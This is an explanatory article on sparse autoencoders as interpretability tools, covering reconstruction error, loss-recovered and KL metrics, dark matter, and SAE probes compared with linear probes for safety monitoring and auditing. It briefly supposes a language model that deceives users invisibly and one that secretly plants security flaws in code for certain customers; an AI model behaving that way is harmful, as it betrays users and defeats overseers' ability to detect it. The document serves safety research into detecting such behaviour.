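# Does Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction Fidelity Matter for AI Safety?

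## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and what does it leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers build SAEs because people can often tell what a dictionary entry stands for, which is seldom true of the raw numbers inside a model. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal computations produce its outputs. Safety researchers took an interest because a model might deceive its users without any sign of it in the text it writes, and a readable account of its internals might expose the deception. However, an SAE does not reproduce the original activity exactly, and a model predicts text less well when it runs on the SAE's version. Researchers disagree about how much this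 limits SAEs as safety tools.

### Why raw activations are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the activations that matter most here belong to the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's initial embedding, and each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own result back. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One could rotate the whole space, and rotate the model's weight matrices to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so there is no reason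 to expect any single entry to mean anything by itself.

In some layers, the individual numbers do have a special status, because the layer applies a non-linear function to each one separately. These numbers are called neurons. Early interpretability researchers tried to interpret them one at a time, but often failed. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

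A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature, here and below, is a concept that the model itself represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect by training a tiny network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference when features are rare, because they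 are seldom active at the same time.

Large models have far more room for this than two dimensions allow. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a model with far more features than neurons, but far fewer features active at once than neurons. How well this picture fits real language models remains unsettled. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or merely useful.

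### The equations

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, one can try to recover that set from enough activations. Two papers from autumn 2023 established SAEs as the way to do this for language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, mainly studied the residual streams of two small open models. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. Both groups found the dictionary entries easier to interpret than neurons.

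Write h for an activation with d numbers. An SAE with m dictionary entries, called *latents*, computes:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

e = h − ĥ

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc detects one pattern in h, b_enc shifts the result, and the function σ (ReLU in the simplest SAEs) turns negative values into zero. The output, z, contains one activation strength per latent, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a latent's direction in activation space, and ĥ, the *reconstruction*, is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their strengths, plus a constant b_dec. The third line defines the *reconstruction error*, e, the part of the activation that the SAE leaves unexplained. Since h = ĥ + e by definition, the error is still part of the model's activation and is missing only from the SAE's readable account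 of it.

Training adjusts the matrices to minimise a loss with two terms, averaged over a large stock of activations, while the language model stays fixed:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second adds up the latents' activation strengths, so a large λ pushes the SAE towards reconstructing each activation from few, weakly active latents. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names a latent by looking at the passages where it is active and guessing what they share.

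Latents and features are worth distinguishing because a latent may capture either something the model represents or a regularity in the text that the model doesn't use. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, and an automated pipeline rated the latents about as interpretable as those from properly trained models. Latents from the random models tended to respond to single tokens, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers, but the standard scores did not reflect this difference.

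### A small example

Suppose an SAE has four latents and its input is h = (3, 2, 1), whose squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. For simplicity, each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, every entry of b_enc is −0.5, and b_dec is zero.

| Latent | Direction | Product with h | After adding −0.5 | Activation in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
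| 3 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, −0.6) | −3.0 | −3.5 | 0 |

Two latents are active, so the reconstruction is 2.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 0.9, 1.2), which leaves an error of (0.5, 1.1, −0.2). The error's squared length is 0.25 + 1.21 + 0.04 = 1.5, or about 11% of the original vector's squared length of 14.

The squared error of 1.5 has two sources. Latents 1 and 2 are each 0.5 too weak, which contributes 0.25 per latent. The remaining 1.0 comes from a component of length one along (0, 0.8, −0.6). This component is at right angles to both active latents, so strengthening them cannot reproduce it, and the dictionary has no latent in that direction.

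The usual summary of such errors over a whole dataset is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. The matching summary of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on a token, which is 2 for the single activation above.

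### Why the error does not go to zero

Even a well-trained SAE leaves some reconstruction error, because a less accurate reconstruction can have a lower loss. In the example with λ = 1, strengths of 2.5 and 1.5 give a loss of 5.5 (1.5 for the squared error plus 4 for the penalty). Restoring the full strengths of 3 and 2 cuts the squared error to 1.0 but raises the penalty to 5, for a higher total of 6. In general, if a latent's ideal strength is a, the expression (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the penalty shrinks every active latent even when its direction is exactly right.

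*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) removed the shrinkage by replacing the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k strongest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. This improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but limiting the number of active latents also causes error. If k is 32, the reconstruction is a sum of 32 directions, which generally cannot equal an arbitrary vector in a space of thousands of dimensions.

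A larger dictionary helps because the 32 active latents can then be chosen from more candidates, but the benefit may have a limit. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained SAEs of up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. Their formula relating error to dictionary size fit much better when they added a constant floor, a level below which error does not fall however large the dictionary. With an unlimited dictionary, the formula still leaves about 20% of the variance unexplained at 32 active latents per token, and about 18% at 128. These figures are extrapolations from one training method, and the group did not know what caused the floor. They suggested that it could be noise, or structure that sums of sparse directions do not fit.

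Letting more latents fire would improve the reconstruction, but sparsity is what makes it readable. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth tradeoff, in which each gain in accuracy reduced sparsity and no setting was a sharp turning point. They also tested both effects in one experiment. They gave a model sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, then tried to make the model name a different person by changing latents one after another. Sparse dictionaries achieved a given shift with fewer changes than a standard statistical decomposition, and a dictionary trained with no sparsity penalty lost that advantage. But the sparser the dictionary, the further the model's predictions stayed from the target even after every change, because the reconstruction was worse.

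Zero reconstruction error would not prove that an SAE had found any structure in the activations. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could also reconstruct perfectly, by giving every possible activation its own entry, but it would reveal no structure.

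FVU also weights errors in every direction of activation space equally, although the model's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Researchers therefore also measure how the error affects the model's predictions. They run the model, replace h with ĥ at one layer, and record the rise in next-token prediction loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to the token that actually follows. This rise is the *loss gap*. In one such swap, Cunningham and colleagues saw perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rise from 25 to 40, a loss gap of about 0.47. *Loss recovered* rescales the gap so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the model with that activation set to zero. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely scored 0.79. Gao and colleagues warn that even a poor reconstruction can score high on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero damages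 the model so much.

### Probes, and three jobs for safety

SAEs have a simpler rival. A *linear probe*, also called a dense probe, is a linear classifier trained directly on raw activations. Someone collects labelled examples, say requests for help with building a weapon and harmless requests, and fits a weight vector w and a constant so that the score w·h + b separates the two. An *SAE probe* is the same kind of classifier trained on the latents z instead. Often it may use only a few of them: in the k-sparse form that Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes, high accuracy at a small k means that the concept lines up with a handful of latents. (This k counts the latents the classifier may consult, whereas the k in TopK counts those active on a token.)

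In the worked example, a linear probe with weights (0, 0.8, −0.6) can distinguish two activations that no SAE probe can. It scores 1 on (3, 2, 1) and 0 on (3, 1.2, 1.6), but both activations produce the same four latent strengths, so more labelled examples would not help an SAE probe. The activations differ by a component that makes up only 7% of the squared length of (3, 2, 1), yet that component carries all of the signal the linear probe uses. If the probe's weights were (1, 0, 0) instead, the SAE would preserve nearly all of the relevant signal, because latent 1 points in that direction.

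Safety researchers want to use model internals for at least three jobs. *Monitoring* means checking a running model's inputs, outputs or activations for a known kind of harm, for example flagging every conversation in which a user seeks instructions for making a pathogen. The target is known in advance and labelled examples are available, so linear probes are a direct alternative to sparse autoencoders.

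*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. A developer might try to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably by strengthening a latent for refusal, which means adding a multiple of that latent's direction to h. This requires the dictionary to have such a latent. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them.

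*Auditing* means investigating a model to find goals, knowledge or behaviours that nobody has specified in advance. For example, an auditor might have to discover before release that a model plants security flaws in the code it writes for certain customers, without being told to look at code. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, which the auditor does not yet have. An SAE gives the auditor a list of candidates to read through, but any behaviour that no latent captures will be missing from it.

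People disagree about how low reconstruction error must be for these jobs. On one view, the activation that an autoencoder leaves unexplained may contain what matters. Cunningham and colleagues described an ambitious hope for the field, a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviours such as deception. A list with gaps cannot support that guarantee. Sharkey and colleagues have a more immediate worry, that large errors make it doubtful whether the latents describe the model faithfully enough. On the opposing view, a tool only needs to work on its task. Gao and colleagues, who did as much as anyone to reduce the error, wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. By that standard, a monitor succeeds if it catches the pathogen requests and fails if it misses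 them, regardless of its FVU.

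## How large is the loss gap, and what is in the unexplained part?

When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE in 2024, the model kept 98.2% of its performance by one measure and about 10% by another. The two measures compare the same rise in loss with different baselines, so a claim that an SAE reconstructs a model well means little unless it states the baseline.

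### Loss recovered

The 98.2% is loss recovered, the score that SAE papers commonly report:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_intact)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation and to 13 when the activation is set to zero. The SAE then recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) = 10/11, or about 91%, of the loss increase caused by zeroing the activation.

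An increase in loss from 2 to 3 is more than a mild drop in quality. In terms of perplexity, a loss of 2 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 means a choice among 20. The score is high because zeroing raises the loss to 13, which is worse than the 11.5 that comes from guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 5, an SAE with the same loss gap would have scored 67%.

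Loss recovered therefore depends heavily on where in the model the SAE sits. Replacing the residual stream with zeros partway through the model deletes everything the earlier layers computed, while zeroing one layer's neurons leaves the rest of the stream intact. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons in a one-layer model and the 98.2% for GPT-4's residual stream therefore aren't directly comparable. Even between neighbouring layers, a smaller loss gap can come with lower loss recovered. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK SAE on each layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The loss gap fell from 0.099 at layer 1 to 0.075 at layer 2, but loss recovered also fell, from 98.7% to 98.3%.

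### Measuring the gap in training compute

Gao and colleagues preferred to compare the model running on the SAE with a smaller training run. Within a family of language models, loss falls along a scaling curve as training compute increases. One can use the curve to estimate how much compute it would take to train an intact model with the same loss as the one running on the SAE, then divide by the compute used to train the original.

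For illustration, suppose that reducible loss (the part above the floor set by the unpredictability of text itself) falls as compute to the power −0.05. Writing R for reducible loss and C for compute:

C_equivalent / C = (R_SAE / R_intact)^(−20)

Cutting training compute tenfold raises reducible loss by only about 12% (a factor of 10^0.05). In the example above, the SAE recovers 91% of the loss, but the loss still rises by half. If all of the model's loss is reducible, that rise is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5^20, or about 3,300.

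This measure also shows why a raw loss gap is hard to interpret without the starting loss. On the same curve, a 0.5 increase in loss is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of about 315 if the loss starts at 1.5, but only by a factor of 8 if it starts at 4.5. Reducing loss by the same amount takes a much larger increase in compute when the loss is already low.

The measure is highly sensitive to small changes in the curve. In the example, changing the exponent from −0.05 to −0.1 reduces the factor from 3,300 to 58. With the original exponent, the factor rises to a million if 1 of the intact model's 2 units of loss is irreducible, because the SAE then doubles the reducible loss. The conversion is most trustworthy when someone has trained a series of similar models and the SAE's damage falls within the range they cover.

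OpenAI had such a series for GPT-4, which makes its 10% figure more informative than most. Around the same time, an informal estimate among interpretability researchers put most SAEs at 1% to 10% of the original compute, or worse, but this was a guess from extrapolated curves, and most papers reported too little to check it. Neither figure measures the share of a model's features that an SAE captures. A large model degraded by an SAE and an intact small model can have the same average loss but fail on quite different text.

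Model size also matters. Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. An SAE recipe that works tolerably on a small model will therefore do worse on a frontier model unless the dictionary grows too.

More recent papers report losses without converting them to compute. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports 97–99% loss recovered for its SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with 8–14% of the variance unexplained. In the layer-by-layer test by Zeng and colleagues, the loss gap ranged from 0.07 at layer 3 to 0.39 at the last layer, corresponding to scores of 98.9% and 94.5%. These figures come from small models, so they don't show whether the gap on a frontier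 model has narrowed since 2024.

### Two more ways to get a flattering number

The measures above use only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the intact model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%, while the SAE's version gives the second 10% and the third 40%. The loss gap is zero and loss recovered is a perfect 1, even though the model's predictions have changed. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* detects the change because it compares the full distributions. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's intact probability and q is its altered probability. Here it is 0.4 × ln 4 − 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.42. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

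The fraction of variance unexplained can also mislead. In many models a few entries of the activation vector reach enormous values on certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the ten models they tested, between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance lay along a single direction because of these outliers. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost exactly, which earns it nearly the whole score. If the direction holds a share w of the variance, then

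FVU outside the direction ≈ total FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance, but the outlier direction accounted for about 99.9% of that total. The SAEs left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, which is about 890 times the reported error.

The outliers also distort judgements about which latents matter. Several overlapping latents can combine to form one direction in infinitely many ways, and each training run finds a different one. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they removed each one. In five of the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. A researcher who studied only the top-ranked latents in such a model would mostly be studying latents specific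 to one training run.

The problem is less severe in some SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was only about twice the total error, and normalising the activations before training substantially reduces the effect in other collections. In Llama-3.1-8B, the outliers are mainly on the first token, and leaving that token out cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Leaving it out barely helps in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share stays at 99.7%.

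### How much of the gap can researchers close?

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and then add the direction back exactly. At the same sparsity, this reduced the damage to the model's predictions by up to 44%. Error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1–5% in the other models they tested, so the method works best where the outliers had done the most harm.

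A more general approach replaces the squared error in the SAE's training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines an *end-to-end* SAE as one trained to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output and its output when it runs on the reconstruction. This takes a lot of compute because every training step has to run the language model forwards and backwards.

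Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a short final training stage gives most of the benefit of end-to-end training. He trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in the ordinary way, then used a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. This reduced the loss gap by 20–50%. In most settings it matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same data, but it did worse when the SAE could use only 20 latents per token.

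On the illustrative curve above, 10% of GPT-4's compute corresponds to a 12% rise in reducible loss. If the same fine-tuning worked equally well on GPT-4, which nobody has shown, the SAE's compute equivalent would rise from 10% to between 16% and 31%. That would be a real improvement, but most of the damage, measured in compute, would remain.

The fine-tuned SAEs also probably don't contain much new information about the model. Karvonen tried fine-tuning the SAE, adding a small linear layer after it, and adjusting the language model's weights to suit it. These different corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. A rank-two correction to the SAE, which can act along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit, and a change that small cannot supply thousands of missing features. Karvonen concluded that ordinary training leaves one common, easily corrected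 source of error, which each of these methods removes.

Some of these corrections close the gap but make the SAE less useful as a description of the model. Adjusting the language model's weights slightly changes the model being studied. Training on KL divergence alone tends to make the reconstructed activations less accurate, because many different activations can lead to the same output. The SAE can then preserve the model's outputs while misrepresenting the computation that produced them, which is why Karvonen kept squared error in the training loss alongside KL divergence. Fine-tuning improved his SAEs' results on some practical interpretability tests and worsened them on others.

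SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately sometimes also preserve the model's output better. When Gao and colleagues changed only the dictionary size, the loss gap fell with squared error along a clean power law. This relation did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training. It can also reverse between methods. *ReSAE* (2026) first removes the part of the activations that a linear map can predict, then trains SAEs on the remainder. On Pythia-1.4B, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. Performance in that setting matters for tracing a computation across layers, because the error from one layer's SAE feeds into the next.

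### Are the errors worse than noise?

Gurnee (2024), as described in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), compared SAE reconstructions with random vectors at the same distance from the original activation. On the residual stream of GPT-2 small, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did. This early result made SAE errors look pathological rather than like random noise, as if they fell on the directions that most affect the model's predictions.

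The effect disappeared when later work changed the comparison. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), and then Lee and Heimersheim (2024), moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. These moves did as much harm as the SAE's errors. This is probably because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A step in a completely random direction mostly changes the activation in ways that real activations rarely differ, and training would have done little to make the model sensitive to such changes. A step towards another real activation changes information that the model uses.

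The corrected result removes the suspicion that SAEs fail in a uniquely harmful way. Their errors do about as much damage as a shift of the same size towards a different activation, which is still considerably more than noise does.

Directions that each have little influence on the output can still matter together. Noroozi and colleagues estimated how strongly a small change along each direction in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B would affect the final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. They then deleted the 768 least influential of the 2,304 directions, without using an SAE. The share of loss recovered fell to 95% at one layer and 92% at another, lower than with their ordinary SAEs at the same layers. When they combined an SAE trained on the influential directions with the exact values of the other 768, the score was 99%. A component that looks negligible on average may therefore carry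 information that some predictions need.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues asked whether the error has any structure, using hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted linear maps on about 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. One map predicted the size of the error from the original activation and accounted for 70–95% of the variation in size for nearly all the SAEs they reported on. A second map, which predicted the whole error vector, including its direction, accounted for 15–72% of the variance depending on the SAE. They summarize this as about half.

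They call the part that the second map predicts *linear error*, and the remainder *nonlinear error*:

linear error = B h

nonlinear error = e − B h

where B is the matrix that best predicts the error e from the activation h.

The worked example in the previous section contains both kinds. The direction missing from its dictionary produces linear error, because one can calculate what the SAE drops by multiplying h by a fixed matrix. The shortfall of 0.5 in each active latent is different. It stays the same however strongly the latent fires, and changes when the latent falls silent, so no single matrix can reproduce it for every activation. (Engels and colleagues checked that shrinkage of this kind does not explain most of the linear error in real SAEs.)

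A high share of linear error suggests that the SAE is failing to learn whole regions of activation space. Adding B h to the reconstruction isn't a quick fix, because B h is a dense vector computed from the raw activation. It would improve accuracy without adding anything a person could interpret.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, widening the dictionary at a fixed number of active latents reduced linear error but left nonlinear error roughly constant. Engels and colleagues infer that the new latents pick up features that were previously part of the linear error. If the trend continues, a very large SAE would still have about as much nonlinear error as a smaller one and, on their fitted curve, some linear error too. This extrapolation is consistent with the floor that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4, which is also extrapolated.

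Three further tests support treating nonlinear error as a different kind of thing:

- Its size was harder to predict from the activation.
- New SAEs trained directly on it reconstructed it less well, and their latents were less interpretable, than SAEs trained on the linear error.
- It raised the model's loss in proportion to its size, just as linear error did.

The last result matters most for safety because it shows that the model uses at least some of what SAEs cannot learn.

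The content of the nonlinear error is still unclear. Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with a slower search that chose the active latents for each activation. This reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so a poor choice of latents explains little of it. Predicting part of the error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced the nonlinear error more. Some of what one layer's SAE misses is apparently easier to describe with latents from earlier layers.

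The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) urges caution about such explanations. It distinguishes structure that a sparse, single-layer dictionary is poorly suited to represent from failures to fit the dictionary. It notes that structure spread over several layers does not by itself force an error at any one of them. Features that lie on a curve do not force an error either, because an SAE may only need more latents to approximate them more closely. The review also notes that researchers use "dark matter", the popular name for the unexplained part, for several different quantities, so figures under that name may not be comparable.

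### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths on the same text. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by the same constant gave a good prediction of a larger SAE's error on that token. The prediction was weaker when the two SAEs differed more in size, but it remained strong throughout. Larger SAEs have lower error overall, but their error is mostly highest on the same passages as that of smaller SAEs.

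The split into linear and nonlinear error offers a partial explanation for why some tokens stay difficult at every dictionary width. Their activations may have a large nonlinear component, which a wider dictionary barely reduces. The limit on active latents may have a similar effect on activations that combine many features, since a wider dictionary does not raise that limit. Both explanations imply that error depends on the text as well as the SAE, and that checking a small SAE's output against a larger one's gives less independent assurance than it appears to.

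An average over a whole dataset hides how the errors are distributed. Two SAEs could have the same FVU even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other concentrates them on a small class of inputs. For a safety tool, it matters a great deal which inputs those are. The size of the error can at least serve as a warning sign, because anyone with the original activation can calculate it for each token while the model runs.

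### A reconstruction that beats the original

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues reported that the model's loss went down when their SAE's reconstructions replaced the original activations. The usual account of the loss gap does not allow for such a decrease.

The ScopeSAE method trains a single TopK SAE on activations from different layers, choosing one layer for each token. To choose, it estimates how much worse the prediction would be if each layer's activation were zero, by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the predicted token. It picks the layer with the highest score relative to the others. At test time, the reconstruction replaces the activation only at the chosen layer.

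On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with 64 active latents, the loss gap was −0.20, which gives a loss recovered of 1.03. The gap was also negative on three other models, from −0.12 on Llama-3.1-8B to −1.15 on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Other measures point the opposite way:

| SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Loss gap | Loss recovered | Normalised squared error | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 109 |
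| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 1.03 | 0.24 | 495 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 0.99 | not reported | 98 |

(The KL figures are large because the calculation appears to add up the divergence over a whole passage of 512 tokens. If so, they come to about 0.2 per token for TopK and 1 for ScopeSAE.)

The method uses the correct next token to choose the layer, which may give it an unfair advantage. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the model's own top guess in place of the correct token, and the gap was still negative, at −0.21. Choosing layers in the same way but using ordinary SAEs gave a positive gap of 0.08, so the choice of layer alone cannot produce the negative gap.

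Their explanation is that the SAE discards parts of the activation that interfere with the prediction. They split the reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it, then added each back. Restoring the part along the gradient lowered the loss by a further 0.11, while restoring the rest raised it by 0.33. This evidence comes from one group's experiments, but the explanation fits where the gains occur. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the intact model's top guess was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. ScopeSAE seems to sharpen predictions that the model already favoured, which lowers the loss when they are right and raises it when they are wrong.

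The fine-tuning experiment is the most informative about fidelity. Zeng and colleagues adjusted only the decoder to bring the model's outputs closer to the original ones. KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 and the loss improvement over the original model disappeared, so the lower loss had depended on the reconstruction being unfaithful.

Loss recovered can therefore exceed 1, and a higher score need not mean a closer match to the model. Converting loss to compute would not fix this. Zeng and colleagues' figures imply a loss of about 3.98 for the intact model and 3.78 with ScopeSAE. On the illustrative curve, the lower loss would correspond to almost three times the model's actual training compute, though nobody had trained it any further. Safety work is concerned with the model that people will deploy, including its mistakes. KL divergence measures distance from that model's predictions, and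 ScopeSAE is more than four times further from them than an ordinary TopK SAE.

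## Do probes built on SAE latents beat ordinary linear probes?

On current evidence, SAE probes rarely beat ordinary linear probes, and a researcher who already has linear probes gains little by adding SAE probes. The main evidence is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which compares the two on 113 classification tasks. In a few other experiments, sparse methods do better under particular conditions. These results suggest that dictionary quality matters at least as much as the size of the reconstruction error.

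### Why a lossy description might still help

Kantamneni and colleagues mainly studied Gemma-2-9B, a Google model. Each of its residual-stream activations has about 3,500 numbers, which an SAE represents with about a hundred active latents. So with plenty of clean training examples, we would expect a linear probe to do better than an SAE probe.

Safety researchers often have only a few examples, or badly labelled ones. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights, so with 20 labelled examples, many different sets of weights would separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels were random. A perfect score on the training data is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on new text. A probe restricted to 16 latents has far fewer ways to fit the data by accident. If the task is to detect ungrammatical text and one of those latents responds to it, a handful of examples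 may be enough to find that latent, and a few wrong labels should do little harm because the other latents can't easily fit them. Kantamneni and colleagues hypothesised that when data were scarce or flawed, this advantage would outweigh the information lost by using latents.

However, choosing the 16 latents also requires labelled examples. A dictionary can hold a million latents, so with few examples, some irrelevant latents will differ between the two classes by chance.

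### How the comparison worked

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, whether the phrase "living room" occurs, or whether a message is hate speech. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. Every probe uses only the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes did best on average.

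The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and have about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. To build an SAE probe, the researchers averaged each latent's activation over the positive and over the negative training examples, then kept the k latents whose two averages differed most. They trained a logistic regression on those latents. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could read and k = 128 for better performance.

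The baselines were five methods trained on raw activations. One was logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, and another first compressed the activations to their main directions of variation. The other three can learn curved boundaries between classes: nearest neighbours, which predicts a label from those of the most similar training examples; XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; and a small neural network.

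The score is *AUC*, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes improve a researcher's toolkit, so they compared toolkits. They call this the "quiver of arrows" design:

1. Train all five baselines and score them on validation data, which the training did not use.
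2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick the highest validation AUC again, and record that method's test AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.86. A researcher choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.03 on the test data. Comparing the highest test scores with and without the SAE probe would hide this loss, because adding a probe can never lower the highest score. It would also require knowing the test results before choosing a probe.

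Kantamneni and Engels first reported that, across more than 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline 27% of the time. This rose to 35% with fewer than 34 training examples and over 60% when many labels were wrong. They called SAE probes a useful addition to the toolkit, but later withdrew the claim because they had no reliable way to choose between methods. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that the SAE probe did score higher on some very noisy datasets, but validation scores could not reliably identify which method would do better. An advantage on some datasets is of little use to someone who can't tell in advance which datasets those are.

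The researchers acknowledge that their design is biased against SAEs. Three dictionary sizes and two values of k give six SAE probes, so one is more likely to do well on the validation data by luck and be selected. But the baselines also did better in direct comparisons with no selection step. A smaller bias favours SAEs, because the researchers used test scores when deciding which SAEs to include.

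### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Type of comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | Toolkits | Chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average AUC fell slightly |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkits | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | Positives from 5% to 95% of examples | Toolkits | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
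| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Test texts that differ in kind from the training texts, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so validation scores are a poor guide to which method to deploy.

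SAE probes did not improve results even though the selection step chose them on up to 40 datasets in some conditions, most often when training data were scarce. They were chosen this often partly because several methods had perfect validation scores with very few examples, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of SAEs, they again found no improvement in the first four conditions, though SAE probes were clearly better on a few individual tasks.

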